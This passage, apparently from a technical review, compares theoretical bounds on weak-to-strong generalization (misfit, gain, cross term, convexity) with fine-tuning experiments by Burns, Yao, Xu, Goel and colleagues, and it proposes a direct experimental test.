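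Yao and colleagues also tested how pretraining affects language models, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining. The teachers were models from the same families with about a billion parameters, and the tasks were the preference datasets CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF. Students based on early versions, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their teachers. Students based on later versions did, and their accuracy then levelled off. For Pythia on CAI-Harmless, the accuracy of a linear classifier on each version's features explained about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy.

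These results are good evidence that pretraining matters, but not good evidence for the theory of non-convex training. Each student was a linear head on a frozen network, so training its weights with cross-entropy was a convex problem. The results fit the simpler explanation that pretraining gives the network features from which a linear head can compute the answer. Having such features is close to what realisability requires.

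### How much still depends on convexity

| Analysis | Inputs | Student's starting point | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | signal patches and Gaussian noise | small random filters | classification error |
| Moniri and Hassani | Gaussian | knows the hard direction | alignment after one step |
| Awano and Suzuki | mostly Gaussian in one subspace | knows each task's subspace | alignment of neurons |
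| Yao and colleagues | Gaussian with a dominant direction | close to the target | distance from the target's weights |

Of these proofs, only Yao and colleagues' depends on a locally convex objective. In the first phase of Awano and Suzuki's proof, the pull proportional to z corresponds to a concave term in the objective, −cz²/2 with c positive. This term makes z = 0 unstable, so the student moves away from it. Only the last phase resembles descent in a convex region, because each step then shrinks the unwanted components by a constant factor. Oh and colleagues instead track how much of each signal and each noise patch every filter has absorbed.

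The function class is not convex even where the objective is locally convex, so the projection theorem does not apply. None of these papers proves that the gain is at least the misfit, and a developer could not use their theorems to estimate the gain from unlabelled data.

The students in these proofs are also far from a transformer trained on text. None has attention layers or more than one trained hidden layer, and any separate output layer has fixed weights. The proofs rely on exact formulas for Gaussian inputs or on noise that is independent across examples, whereas text consists of discrete, strongly dependent tokens. Awano and Suzuki's assumption about subspaces has some support, because other researchers have found linear representations of more than 500 concepts in large models. But Awano and Suzuki's proof also requires almost all the training inputs to lie in the right subspace,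 with a share smaller than about 1/√s outside it.

The constants in these theorems are therefore unlikely to apply to language models. The order of events in Oh and colleagues' analysis is more likely to apply, because it depends mainly on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones for a pattern that the student can learn. Researchers can test this order by fully fine-tuning a student and checking whether its accuracy on true labels peaks before it has fitted its teacher's errors.

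## Language models fine-tuned in full: do the bounds describe them?

Burns and colleagues ran such a check in 2023 on models that predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the data. Since these students had not yet seen the data twice, they had learned patterns in the teacher's errors that carried over to new inputs. This is closer to what happens when a random-feature student trains for too long than to Oh and colleagues' analysis, in which the student memorises wrong labels over repeated passes.

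### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For text classification, they converted 22 datasets into yes-or-no questions. They fine-tuned a small model on the true labels of one half of each dataset, used it to assign probabilities to the answers in the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on those probabilities.

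They also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels to get a ceiling, and reported how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Passes through the data | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 2 | over 20% even for very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
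| Chess puzzles | 5 | near zero for the smallest teachers, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | 1 | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Nearly all students beat their teachers. In chess, though, some students of much weaker teachers did worse than the same pretrained model without fine-tuning. This would be consistent with the projection theorem, which compares a student with its teacher, not with the pretrained model.

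Stopping each run when true accuracy peaked would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on text classification and 5 on preferences. A developer without true labels cannot do this. Stopping based on agreement with the teacher on held-out inputs gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

### Agreement with the teacher

Burns and colleagues measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer on test inputs. For yes-or-no answers, we can relate this directly to the projection theorem. Let c be the share of inputs on which the student corrects a wrong teacher label, and b the share on which it overrules a correct one. Counting answers,

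misfit = c + b and gain = c − b,

so the gain is the misfit minus 2b. If we code the answers as 0 and 1, squared loss is the same as the error rate, and −2b is the cross term 2E[(g − s)(s − t)] from the projection proof. The theorem's inequality then holds only if the student never overrules a correct label.

Students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were correct, so they must have repeated some of the teachers' errors. Larger students repeated fewer of them, despite having more capacity to copy. The projection theorem does not explain this, because enlarging a function class cannot raise the smallest possible misfit. More likely, training stopped before reaching the best fit, or the larger models' pretrained features made the teachers' errors harder to learn.

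A larger misfit did not always come with a larger gain. In chess, agreement with the teacher also fell as students grew, but with the smallest teachers the students' accuracy stayed roughly flat. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can disagree with its teacher by making a different mistake. This adds to the misfit without changing the gain.

### Rewarding the student for confidence

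Burns and colleagues got much better results on text classification with an auxiliary confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own answers. It is equivalent to replacing the teacher's probability t with

(1 − α)t + αŝ,

where ŝ is 1 if the student's current probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, a teacher's label of 0.4 becomes 0.85 if the student favours "yes". For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

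The student's agreement with its teacher decreased mainly on inputs that the teacher had labelled wrongly, so c rose more than b. In a few cases the student agreed with the true labels more often than with its teacher's labels. For yes-or-no answers, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of its teacher's errors.

The projection theorem does not cover this method, because the labels the student fits depend on its own predictions. The threshold also adds information about the target. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which matched the balanced classes in their datasets.

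The confidence loss helped much less in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, where Xu and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen models. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, it lowered accuracy for five of six teacher-student pairs on CAI-Harmless and raised accuracy for all six on HH-RLHF, with changes ranging from −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the models in each pair were much closer in size than those in Burns and colleagues' most extreme pairs.

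Burns and colleagues tried some methods that the theories might recommend. In preliminary tests, stronger weight decay and LoRA gave no significant improvement. Penalising students for answering rephrased inputs differently made no difference on the datasets they tried, although it should help if a teacher's errors are scattered among correctly labelled paraphrases. They did not tune these methods fully, so the penalty's failure is only weak evidence that the teachers' errors fill whole clusters of similar inputs.

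### Linear heads compared with full fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues trained models on true labels for a subset of the text datasets. Logistic heads on frozen features reached an average accuracy of 72%, while full fine-tuning reached 82%. A linear head on the frozen features therefore probably could not represent the target, so realisability would fail for such a student.

Fine-tuning on the teacher's labels improved the features. Burns and colleagues then trained a new head on those features with true labels, and it reached 78% accuracy. This experiment is close to the measurement needed for the stationary-point bound. For a student with a linear output layer and squared loss, D² is at most the risk of the best linear head on the trained features, and the bound guarantees a gain if the misfit exceeds 4D².

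An accuracy of 78% is too low for this to be useful. If a head gave its preferred answer a probability of 0.78 every time and was right 78% of the time, its squared error would be 0.17. The misfit would then have to exceed 0.69, which is implausibly large for probabilities. The true D² could be much smaller, because it also accounts for what small changes to the earlier layers could express.

When trained on teachers' labels, linear heads and fully fine-tuned students showed similar trends across model sizes, although full fine-tuning gave higher accuracy. The similarity suggests that similar mechanisms may produce both trends, but it does not show that the gain matches the misfit in either case.

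### Training for longer

Yao and colleagues tested whether longer training makes a student imitate its teacher more closely. Their teachers were the smallest GPT-2 model and Pythia-70M, and the students were larger models from the same families. They trained each student on 4,000 teacher-labelled examples from CAI-Harmless. They do not explicitly say that training updated all the layers, but their learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is typical of full fine-tuning.

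With more passes through the data, the students' accuracy and calibration error both fell towards their teachers' levels. The largest GPT-2 student's accuracy eventually fell below its teacher's 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the teacher's labels.

But an exact copy of the teacher would score 90.95%, the same as the teacher, so a student that scores lower must still disagree with its teacher on some test inputs and be wrong on most of those. Longer training presumably lowered the misfit on the training inputs, but the misfit on new inputs could have stayed the same or risen. Yao and colleagues do not report the misfit on new inputs for the language models. Their experiment shows that long training can eliminate the gain, but it does not show that the student converged to its teacher.

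### Bias and variance

Xu and colleagues estimated how much of the students' loss was bias (the loss of the average student) and how much was variance. For cross-entropy, averaging the students means averaging their log-probabilities. They compared three sizes of GPT-2 student and two sizes of Qwen student on the Amazon Polarity reviews.

Bias was much larger than variance. Larger students had lower loss mainly because their bias was lower, while training on an ensemble of teachers mainly reduced variance. The difference between students trained on single teachers and those trained on ensembles was smaller for larger students. Xu and colleagues interpret this as larger students approaching their posterior mean teachers.

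They note that their finding differs from Dong and colleagues' theory, which mainly concerns teachers whose errors come from variance. The finding is also hard to reconcile with their own explanation of the gain. If every student equals its posterior mean teacher, the average student equals the average teacher, so the two have the same bias and the gain comes entirely from removing variance. A larger student could not reduce the bias this way, so the lower bias in the experiments must have another cause, such as better pretrained features.

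Xu and colleagues' results may differ from Dong and colleagues' partly because the two papers define variance differently. Xu and colleagues' teachers all came from one pretrained model, so any error they shared from pretraining counted as bias. In Dong and colleagues' theory, variance comes from noise in the true labels. Datasets with noisier labels might therefore show a different balance of bias and variance. Xue and colleagues' theory, in which the teacher's features miss part of the target, fits the Amazon Polarity results better because it concerns bias.

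### Misfit or inherited error

The misfit measures only what the student discards from its teacher, not the errors it inherits. Li and Cai's analysis of linear heads gives the clearest theoretical reason to look at those inherited errors too. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, but the student's risk is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

Li and Cai also used simulations to test how well a teacher's accuracy predicts its value to a student. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the teachers' errors had no preferred direction, but 0.34 when the errors were structured. They leave open whether this happens in practice, and their theory does not cover nonlinear fine-tuning.

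Burns and colleagues found some indirect evidence in language models by adding a sentence to each prompt that revealed the teacher's answer. The teacher's labels stayed the same, but copying them became trivial. The average share of the gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. This shows that the teacher's accuracy alone does not determine the student's gain. However, the experiment does not separate misfit from inherited error, because easier copying lowers the misfit and raises the inherited error.

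In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether the similarity between teacher and student before training predicts the gain. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and fine-tuned the students on 15 text tasks with Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. They do not specify in the main text whether they updated all the parameters.

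Their measure of similarity is (o − e)/(1 − e). Here o is the probability that the two models give the same answer if we sample from their predictions, and e is the probability that independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5.

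Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, the correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity before training may indicate which errors a student will inherit, since a student can easily learn errors it already makes. But a dissimilar pair may also have a larger misfit after training, so this result does not show whether similarity before training or misfit after it is the better predictor. Calculating e also requires true labels.

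Goel and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of c and b. The teachers were right on 79.2% of inputs and their students on 82.5%, a gain of 3.3 points. Either the teachers or students trained on true labels were right on 89.2% of inputs, so the students trained on true labels were right on 10% of inputs where the teachers were wrong. The students trained on the teachers' labels answered 71.9% of those inputs correctly, so c was at least 7.2 points. Since b is c minus the gain, b was at least 3.9 points, and the misfit was at least 11 points.

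The misfit was more than three times the gain. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies averages over different tasks, but the difference is large enough that the projection inequality almost certainly fails when we count answers. It could still hold for probabilities, because a student that predicts 0.49 where its teacher predicts 0.51 gives a different answer, but the squared difference is only 0.0004.

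Inherited errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions, grouping them by accuracy and comparing models from different developers within each group. Errors were more similar in the more accurate groups. If this holds for future teachers and students, students will have fewer opportunities to correct their teachers' errors.

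### What a direct test would record

The experiments on fine-tuned language models measured several quantities related to the bounds, but mostly used the models' answers rather than the losses in the theorems.

| Quantity in the bounds | Closest measurement |
|---|---|
| Teacher's and student's risk | accuracy in all the experiments; cross-entropy for Xu and colleagues' students |
| Misfit | share of answers that differ, in Burns and colleagues |
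| Cross term | a rough estimate for answers, from Goel and colleagues' averages |
| Distance from the target to the student's class | accuracy of students trained on true labels |
| Student's distance from its posterior mean teacher | indirect, from Xu and colleagues' ensembles |

A direct test would use one task, one teacher and one pretrained network. Researchers would train two students on the same teacher labels with squared loss: a linear head on the frozen network, and the whole network with a linear output layer. On new inputs with true labels y, they would record four averages for each student:

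- the teacher's risk, E[(t − y)²];
- the student's risk, E[(s − y)²];
- the misfit, E[(s − t)²];
- the cross term, 2E[(y − s)(s − t)].

The teacher's risk always equals the sum of the other three, which is a check on the calculation. Random noise in the true labels adds the same expected amount to both risks, so it does not bias the gain or the cross term. If all outputs and labels lie between 0 and 1 and the misfit is 0.04, the standard error of the cross term is at most 0.4/√n. With 4,000 test examples, this bound is about 0.006.

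A negative cross term would mean the gain is smaller than the misfit. The researchers could test whether an unrealisable target is responsible by training a second copy of each student on true labels and using its predictions in place of y, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju did for heads on frozen features.

With this target, the cross term also tests the main step of the projection proof. If the term is negative, mixing a little of the target's predictions into the student's would fit the teacher better, which is impossible if the student is already the best fit in a convex class. A negative value on the training inputs would point to non-convexity or incomplete training, and further training from several starting points could help distinguish the two. If the value is negative only on new inputs, that would point to finite data as the cause.

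Repeating the test with teachers of different accuracies would show whether misfit or inherited error better predicts the risk of a fully fine-tuned student. The comparison would be fairer if the inherited error were estimated from the linear head, because the errors that the fully fine-tuned student repeats are already part of the risk being predicted.

The same experiment could test whether Li and Cai's theory applies to full fine-tuning. If the learner is linear, a student trained on the average of two teachers' labels is the average of the students trained on each teacher alone. Researchers could train all three students from the same starting weights, with the inputs in the same order, and check whether the first student's predictions match the average of the other two students' predictions.
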